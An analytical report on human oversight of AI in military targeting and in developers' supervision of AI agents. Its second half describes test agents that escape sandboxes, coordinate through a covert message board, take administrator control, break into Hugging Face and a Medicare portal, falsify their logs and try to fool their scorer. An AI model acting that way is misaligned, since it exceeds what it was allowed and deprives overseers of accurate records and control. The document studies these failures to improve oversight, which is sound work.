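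The missiles struck at about 10:45 a.m. local time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Bloomberg counted two Tomahawk cruise missiles, but in July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the number of munitions and the full list of the dead were still unknown.

Published death tolls for the Minab school attack range from about 150 to 180. The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI* (2026) attributes an early figure of at least 175 to Iran's ambassador to the United Nations. Military Times cites UN and Iranian officials for a total of at least 168 dead, while Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, cites Iranian state media for 168 dead children. In early April the prosecutor in Minab announced a final toll of 156, which included 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School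 Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, searched dozens of sources for victims' names and recorded at least 157 dead. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

The figures of 156 and 157 seem the most reliable. Airwars worked from names, and an Iranian prosecutor had no obvious reason to announce fewer deaths than his government had already claimed.

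### Old data and fast planning

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts rather than AI for missing the school or failing to record it, although an internet search could have found it. Software that can read far more than any analyst might have caught the error. General Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, which led to the system, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career field while the armed forces concentrated on counterterrorism. As early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

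The legal scholars Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI did not necessarily create the false record. They object that AI turned the record into a strike quickly and on a large scale, leaving people fewer chances to verify it. They value the slow steps in a targeting process because those steps give people room to doubt. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that once a fast pace becomes normal, armies will consider less checking feasible.

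Bloomberg reported in September, after an investigation, that some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes the software, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both statements are accurate, these staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility and, like the Patriot crews of 2003, trusted a system without knowing what it could miss.

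This supports part of each side's argument. The record was false before any software used it, but people's trust in the software may have led them to check it less. Time pressure matters less than Woodcock and Dorsey suggest, because the entry had been wrong for years before the war, when nobody was in a hurry, and several reviews had not corrected it. More time in February would have helped only if reviewers had used it to obtain a recent image or search outside the database. The claim that AI would have caught the error is unproven, since planners were already using AI and the error went uncorrected.

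Automation could still help if staff used it to decide which targets to check. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten of 1,000 listed targets have become civilian sites and that a thorough check takes an analyst an hour. Checking every target would take 1,000 hours. If software compared each entry with public maps and recent images, and flagged eight of the ten civilian sites and 5% of the others, analysts would have about 58 targets to check, which a few people could do in two days. They would still miss two civilian sites, and flagging would not help if no one had the authority to hold back a target. Commanders could also use the time saved to strike more targets, as they appear to have done in February.

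The number of strikes matters even if each decision becomes more accurate. According to Democracy Now!, the Trump administration said American forces had struck 11,000 targets in Iran. If one in 1,000 of these had been a misidentified civilian site, American forces would have struck about 11 such sites.

### The unreleased inquiry and the changes to Maven

Michigan Public (2026) reported in March, citing an unnamed official, that a preliminary military assessment had found the United States at fault. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cites two officials for the same finding. A formal investigation followed, and on 19 May the head of CENTCOM, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that it was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

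By mid-October the Pentagon had not published its report on the Iran school strike. According to the Bloomberg story *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, carried by The Straits Times, officials intended to withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. They said it had been nearly complete for several months, though the Pentagon's official position was that the investigation was continuing. Drafts of the defence bill in both chambers of Congress included provisions to compel its release. Without the report, press explanations of the strike come largely from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame from their own office to another, or to the software.

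The only official finding published by that date came from a UN-backed fact-finding mission, which reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The White House dismissed the UN body behind the mission, but according to Zee News, the United States has not disputed responsibility for the strike. Fragments found at the site came from a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not possess.

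Palantir has since changed Maven. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said it had already found some anomalies. Nobody has published how many it found, how many were real errors or how many it overlooked.

If this check uses only the target database, it will repeat the database's mistakes. Some targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps, which would be a more independent source. But staff who already expected Maven to catch old intelligence may rely on it even more once it catches some. In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, made Maven an established Pentagon programme and pushed for every branch of the armed forces to adopt it by September.

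### The Chinese ship

The false information about the Chinese ship was new and came from a chatbot. CNN broke the story on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article relies on unnamed sources, four of whom described the military's preparations. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

During the war with Iran, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, then sent it out. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in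 the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo and stopped the operation.

One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The first claim is easier to accept than the second, because boarding the vessel could have caused a serious crisis, but nobody knows how China would have responded. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that it is also unclear whether the analyst knew the interpretation was wrong, and what checks anyone made before the report reached the people planning the operation.

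Commanders treated the document as ordinary intelligence because it looked like ordinary intelligence. A standard layout normally gives some assurance, since an analyst who has to set out her sources and reasoning may notice that they are weak. Suppose, to use invented figures, that analysts completed such a report for 90% of well-supported findings but only 10% of poorly supported ones. A reader who thought both kinds equally likely beforehand could be 90% confident that a finding reported this way was well supported. If a chatbot will complete the report for 90% of both kinds, her confidence should stay at 50%, but it will still rise to 90% if she doesn't know that AI wrote the report.

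A single finished report can also hide how its evidence fits together. Readers told that a conclusion draws on both public sources and intercepted signals may assume that each supports it independently, when a chatbot may have reached it only by combining them wrongly. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, says in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She adds that AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

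Keating calls the episode an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, if the analyst could have checked the chatbot's answer against the original intelligence and did not. It fits the commanders poorly, because they do not seem to have known that a machine had produced the finding. Teaching them to be sceptical of AI would have helped only if the report had disclosed that AI was used. Shanahan's proposal to require such disclosure in nuclear assessments would be useful here too.

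### Why officials caught the error about the ship

The table compares the two cases.

| | Minab school | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the error | A database entry that staff had not updated | A chatbot's interpretation of intelligence about cargo |
| Why people trusted it | It was in the official target database | It looked like an ordinary intelligence report |
| Evidence against it | A 2019 note, newer images and public websites | The details are not public |
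| Operations under way | More than 1,000 strikes in a day | One planned boarding |
| Last check | Unclear whether anyone vetted the intelligence | Officials re-examined the report shortly before the boarding |

CNN did not report what prompted officials to look again, so the reasons they succeeded are partly guesswork. Boarding a Chinese vessel was unusual and obviously dangerous, so senior people had reason to ask how good the evidence was. They had much less reason to ask about one more Revolutionary Guard compound on a list of 1,000. The case against the ship also depended on one recent report, whose author someone could presumably question. The Minab entry was years old, and the analyst's note that contradicted it was in another system.

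If officials check most carefully when an operation looks dangerous, they will overlook errors that make an operation look routine. The strike at Minab would have attracted scrutiny if anyone had known the target was a school, but the false classification hid this. The warning about the ship's cargo, by contrast, was alarming from the start. Requiring a recent image of every target would protect against errors that make a target look routine better than letting staff decide which targets seem doubtful, though it would also take more time.

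Officials found the mistake only after aircraft had taken off, and perhaps by luck, so its discovery is weak evidence that the system works. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the armed forces had no shared guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that one source told CNN there was no real guidance on how having a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths.

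### Approval and control

The Pentagon's answer to such concerns is that "we follow the law and humans make decisions," as Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Lyngaas. A Pentagon official added that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully. Nothing published so far contradicts Hegseth's statement in the Minab case. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that the available reporting does not show an AI system deciding by itself to attack the school. But leaving the decision to humans did not protect the pupils when those humans believed the site was military.

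The law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where they may use AI in the steps leading to a strike. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the Minab investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. A commander who approves hundreds of targets in a day has to trust the process behind them, so whether that reliance was reasonable depends largely on what the commander knew about how old the records were.

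Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about human control. According to *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026), the company refused to remove its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon cancelled its contract and turned to OpenAI. President Trump declared that the government would stop using Anthropic's tools, but The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported that the military used them in the attack on Iran within hours. The two sides went to court, and by September Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* described the company as having been "briefly banned". A restriction on autonomous weapons would probably not have prevented the strike on Minab, where people approved the target.

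In September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times. She said that the person who approves often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She wanted tests, under realistic time pressure, of whether operators can interrupt a system. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that small changes in a statistical system's input can greatly change its output, and that investigators may be unable to reconstruct why.

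The commission opened the hearing with a case from Kirkuk in 2004. Nick Ellison, an American squad leader, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison had information that no database contained, and he had the authority to act on it. Officers who approve a distant target from a list are much less likely to notice such a sign.

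The witnesses gave arguments and examples but did not measure how often approval fails. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, asked to what extent the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes, and recommended reviews after each operation. He also said AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in images. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties identify any part AI had played, which the law does not currently require. An inspector general's review in May had found that the Pentagon had stopped funding a system for managing data on civilian harm. Even complete casualty reports would not show how often reviewers reject targets that Maven presents, or how long they spend on each one. Those figures would be more direct evidence of whether people control the outcome.

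## Developers' supervision of AI agents in 2026

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and limited human direction. A developer may run thousands of copies at once in training and tests. Staff cannot approve every action, so they are on the loop and can stop a run if they see trouble. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the strike on the school at Minab, this attack had no human approval. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents were responsible.

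The main source for what the staff knew is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate key findings, but no independent investigator appears to have examined how the staff responded. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied what the agents did. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information. OpenAI's terms did not include tracing the behaviour to its causes in training or judging the company's remedies, although METR had called for investigations that do both, according to The Decoder.

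### Warnings before the attack

The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them apart from one another and from the internet. All the sandboxes got their software from a shared server. Some tasks were impossible, which OpenAI had not intended, and agents that could not complete them looked for other ways to get a passing score. In May some of them began using the server as a message board to leave notes for one another. The table shows what staff could see from then on.

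| Date | What staff could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Began training another model with access to the server on 11 June |
| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to a test whose agents were using the message board | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | The server had failed, and agents had taken administrator control of it | Rebuilt it, closed the weaknesses they had found, and resumed tests on 7 July |
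| 16 July | Hugging Face's public notice of an attack by unidentified AI agents | Asked the next day whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Contacted Hugging Face and learned of the connection |

On 11 June, OpenAI began training the model that later carried out most of the attack. This date comes from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

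The responders of 27 June knew about the message board. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that it existed or that the agents' communication mattered. The company does not explain how the information was lost. At Minab, too, an analyst had recorded the decisive fact where the decision-makers did not see it. Because the leaders at OpenAI did not know about the message board, the July incident looked like a server fault, and the engineers repaired the server. Agents were back on the internet by another route just after midnight on 8 July.

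It is also unclear why the on-call staff let the test continue in June. They may have been used to seeing agents cheat. Agents often find ways to score well without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking, and OpenAI had patched most of the cases it had seen. Staff who often see cheating may mistake a more serious case for another example of it, much as the operators at Natanz blamed unreliable centrifuges. OpenAI also concedes that such behaviour does not fit neatly into either its safety incident or its security incident category.

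Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says more gently that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' harsher wording seems fair for 27 June, when staff considered stopping the test. They had two weeks to act before the attack on Hugging Face began, whereas Captain Rogers of the Vincennes had less than five minutes.

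### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and several alerts taken together revealed the intrusion. Its staff removed the attackers, replaced the stolen credentials and published a notice on 16 July. They did not yet know which model was behind the attack.

OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the attack on Hugging Face. The alert of 19 July concerned the agents' later activity on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because its attackers had stolen them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July,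 OpenAI might have taken much longer to connect its agents to the attack.

The agents kept running after the alert sounded, and almost five hours later one of them created a new administrator account. Early the next day responders removed 22 such accounts, and OpenAI blocked the test from running. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. By 23 July staff believed they had shut down every run that used the experimental model or closely related models, but on 29 July they found another version still running. Staff had always had the authority to stop the agents, but they had no reliable way to find them all.

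### What the agents did

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for the answers. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but many joined to help the group.

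The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of them small, obvious trials. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators. If agents can alter the record that supervisors rely on, they can mislead the supervisors with false information, as happened to the operators at Natanz.

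According to both reports, the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and there was little sign that they tried to deceive people. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, but OpenAI had not set up that check. They still put much of their effort into evading it, so an announced safeguard may encourage concealment as well as obedience.

### Stopping by default

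OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to a growing share of its training and tests. The monitoring had previously concentrated on agents that help OpenAI's staff write code. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also developing a way to end a test if nobody answers the page.

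Under the old arrangement, a run continued unless someone decided to stop it. Under the new one, uncertainty is a reason to stop. This makes sense when a needless pause is cheap. If such a pause costs *C* and letting a real breach continue costs *L*, pausing is the better choice whenever the probability of a breach exceeds

*C*/(*C* + *L*).

If a breach would do 99 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause, a pause is justified once the probability of a breach exceeds 1%. The same reasoning justified starting the bombers' engines in June 1980, but it would not have justified a launch.

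OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its search for such behaviour after it knew what had happened, and the monitor may do worse on behaviour nobody has seen before. Staff had also received a warning two weeks before the attack and let the test continue. The 30-minute rule addresses that failure more directly than an earlier alert would. The rule may become less effective over time if false alarms are common, because staff who are paged every night may tire of checking, as the guards at Y-12 apparently did.

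### The Medicare portal

While reviewing other training runs after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that an unreleased model had got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on 18 June. The model accessed non-public statistics but, according to OpenAI, no personal health records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, by e-mailing a publicly available address.

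The delay before August was a failure of detection, but OpenAI then chose to wait. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that staff had treated the matter as technical and looked for technical counterparts instead of contacting ministers. Kwon apologised and said that the company would now notify those affected even when its information was incomplete. As in Hawaii in 2018, people who had found an error had no established way of telling those it affected.

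Hugging Face had discovered its intruders unaided, but the Australian agency learned of its breach from an OpenAI e-mail. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light without that e-mail. Developers therefore cannot rely on the organisations whose systems their agents enter to catch what their own supervision misses. By the hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It had found that agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

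Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in unintended ways. The company had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, much faster than the earlier 84 days. The monitoring had shortened the delay but had not prevented the hack. Anthropic, a rival developer, told the inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website. This evidence is useful, but it comes from the company's search of its own records.

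### More work than people can read

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. If the average transcript had three million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to read one and about 195,000 hours, or about a century of full-time work, to read them all.

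Wijk and colleagues therefore delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which used about $400,000 worth of computing. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A third described an intruder's plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The reviewing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had lied to them. If the reviewer and the agent under review are the same model, they may share blind spots, which is a common cause of failure.

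Hugging Face happened to use a more independent reviewer, an openly available model running on its own computers. The commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. With the open model, it reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. According to Information Age, OpenAI is using its own models to help search about 50 petabytes of data in its wider review, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

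Ordinary users of agents also stop checking every step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. When the agent does ask, users approve about 93% of requests, according to another Anthropic article. In effect, many users move from being in the loop to being on the loop as they gain experience.

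People can approve most requests and still be careful, since most requests may be harmless. A better measure of their care is how many of the harmful requests they refuse. If one request in 100 is harmful, a user who approves 93% of all requests could be refusing every harmful one or none. Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new users do, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which suggests that they are still paying some attention. But they may also be giving the agent harder work that needs more correction.

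Programmers usually review one another's code before it enters a shared program, and agents increase the amount to review. In a study by He and colleagues, code submissions from 802 developers reached 2.09 times the baseline. If total review time stayed the same, a 30-minute review would have to shrink to about 14 minutes. A company can give people more time to review, but then it loses part of what it gained from faster writing. Having another AI system read the code first also saves time, provided that it does not share the faults of the system that wrote the code.

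### A refusal, and the power of persuasion

In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, agents used false identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer, the person who decides which changes enter a program, rejected it.

A maintainer can check the code, which the agents' messages cannot change, and has the authority to refuse. Support from several identities would have given the maintainer no further evidence, because all of them depended on the same agents. The agreement among the crew of the Vincennes was weak evidence for a similar reason. However, one refusal does not show how often maintainers refuse.

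A similar campaign, presumably run by people, succeeded a few years earlier. In 2022 several accounts, probably fake, pressed the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, to share control of it. Someone using the name Jia Tan gained his trust and later added a backdoor to the program that could let an intruder into other people's computers. An engineer at Microsoft found the backdoor in March 2024, largely by luck, after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long.

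AI may be better than people at this kind of pressure. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. A code reviewer differs from a potential donor because she can inspect the code and has a duty to refuse it if it is bad. The findings matter more where a supervisor has only the agent's explanation to go on. It would help if supervisors looked at the work before reading the agent's case for it.

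The July agents mainly persuaded one another. Some pressed others to join experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks.

### AI systems as insiders

Some researchers compare AI agents with human insiders because agents start with access granted by their developer or user. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) propose that the US government apply its insider-threat rules to AI models in sensitive posts. Under their definition, an insider has authorised access and takes actions that can damage national security, intentionally or not. AI models now run on classified American networks, but most of the rules refer to "a person" or "personnel". Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test models in the conditions of each post, monitor them continuously, and withdraw access from any that show disqualifying behaviour.

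The July incident fits this description well. Before they broke into anything, the agents built their first message board with credentials OpenAI had given them for another purpose. Some of the proposal's evidence is weaker, because it comes from experiments designed to provoke misconduct. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models may not behave the same way in use.

The claim that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people goes too far, partly because models and people are screened differently. An official who vets a soldier sees a small part of her life, whereas a developer can record everything a model does in training. When OpenAI searched its training records after the attack, it found that the experimental model had increasingly probed its surroundings for unintended tools, and that training had rewarded this when it worked. Serious cases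 of unauthorised communication had also become more common.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model. Suppose again that one guard in 1,000 is a traitor. A force of 1,200 guards then has a 70% chance of including at least one traitor, but probably has no more than two or three. If a model instead has one chance in 1,000 of a flaw that makes every copy a traitor, there is only a 0.1% chance that 1,200 copies include any traitors, but if they do, all 1,200 are traitors. The average number of traitors is 1.2 in both cases.

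| | At least one traitor | Number if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 guards, each judged separately | 70% | Usually one to three |
| 1,200 copies of one model | 0.1% | 1,200 |

The two-person rule protects fairly well against a disloyal guard, whose partner is almost certainly loyal, but not against a flawed AI agent paired with a copy of itself, because the copy has the same flaw. Fellow agents are not much use as witnesses either. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in.

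Real copies are less uniform than this. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, but only about 1,200 appeared on the main message board, so the 90% describes only agents that had found the board and stayed. An agent's behavior depended on its task and on whose messages it read. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the 22% that no model had ever solved. Testing a model only on solvable tasks could therefore have made it look much safer than it was.

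### Limits of the nuclear comparison

Writers on AI policy often draw lessons from nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital, hard to detect, and changes quickly and unpredictably. Private companies do much of the research, and experts disagree about the dangers.

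Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful because it provides concepts for describing rivalry between states and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She also thinks people can learn from a nuclear policy that would fail for AI, if they understand why it would fail. Most of the works she reviewed concern treaties, institutions and strategy, and she excluded those that only argue for extending existing law to AI weapons. Her defence of the comparison therefore does not show whether the experience of missile crews and duty officers applies to people who supervise software.

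Some of the lessons from military command apply to supervising AI agents. The duty officers of 1979 and 1980 could dismiss false warnings because they had a direct line to the sensors. OpenAI's staff likewise needed a view of the agents' conduct that the agents could not alter. In both settings, information got lost between shifts and departments, and repeated minor faults made serious ones harder to recognise. These difficulties come from how organisations work, whatever equipment they use.

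The military comparison is weakest for locks. A permissive action link has to stop a thief or a disloyal officer from using a warhead, and the warhead does not help them get past it. An AI agent can look for a way round its own restrictions, as these agents did again within days of the repairs to the server. The lock's designers also knew the one act they had to prevent, whereas an agent takes thousands of actions in a run, nearly all harmless, and the dangerous ones may be ordinary steps in an unusual order.

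Sharing a safeguard may also be difficult. Hatz describes Ding's study of how the United States shared, or failed to share, nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. Sharing complex devices required close technical cooperation and a good deal of trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. Ding applies this to proposals for permissive action links for AI. A developer that found a good way to restrain its agents might hesitate to give a competitor the details for fear of revealing secrets.

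### What developers can do that armies cannot

Supervisors of AI have some advantages over commanders. The Vincennes inquiry had to rely partly on memory, whereas OpenAI had the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that produced each one, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board.

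Developers can also repeat events under different conditions, whereas nobody can rerun the morning of 3 July 1988 to see whether Rogers would still fire with an altitude trend on the large screen. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. With the instructions and software that customers use, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of the rate in the July tests' stripped-down setting. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Both results are preliminary and come from the company that sells the products, but another laboratory could in principle check them.

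Developers can also pause more easily than military commanders. A ship in battle cannot stop while its crew reviews the evidence, but OpenAI halted all training and use of the experimental model on 25 July without endangering anyone. It also locked away the model's files and could shut down every copy it found without first establishing which ones had taken part in the attack, whereas an army cannot so easily withdraw a whole class of suspect guards.

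These advantages help only if people use them in time. The logs existed in June, but no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning in those tests. The logs were also incomplete because sandbox resets had erased part of the record. Even when pausing is safe, it can cause a developer to fall behind its rivals. And once OpenAI had restricted access to the model, the outside investigators could not question or rerun it.

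Testing also carries risks. OpenAI ran the July tests to measure its models' ability to attack computer systems, and switched off some safeguards to get an accurate measurement. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. Live-fire exercises carry the same kind of risk, so armies hold them on closed ranges. OpenAI's sandbox was supposed to provide similar containment, but its staff had known since late May that agents could get out of it.
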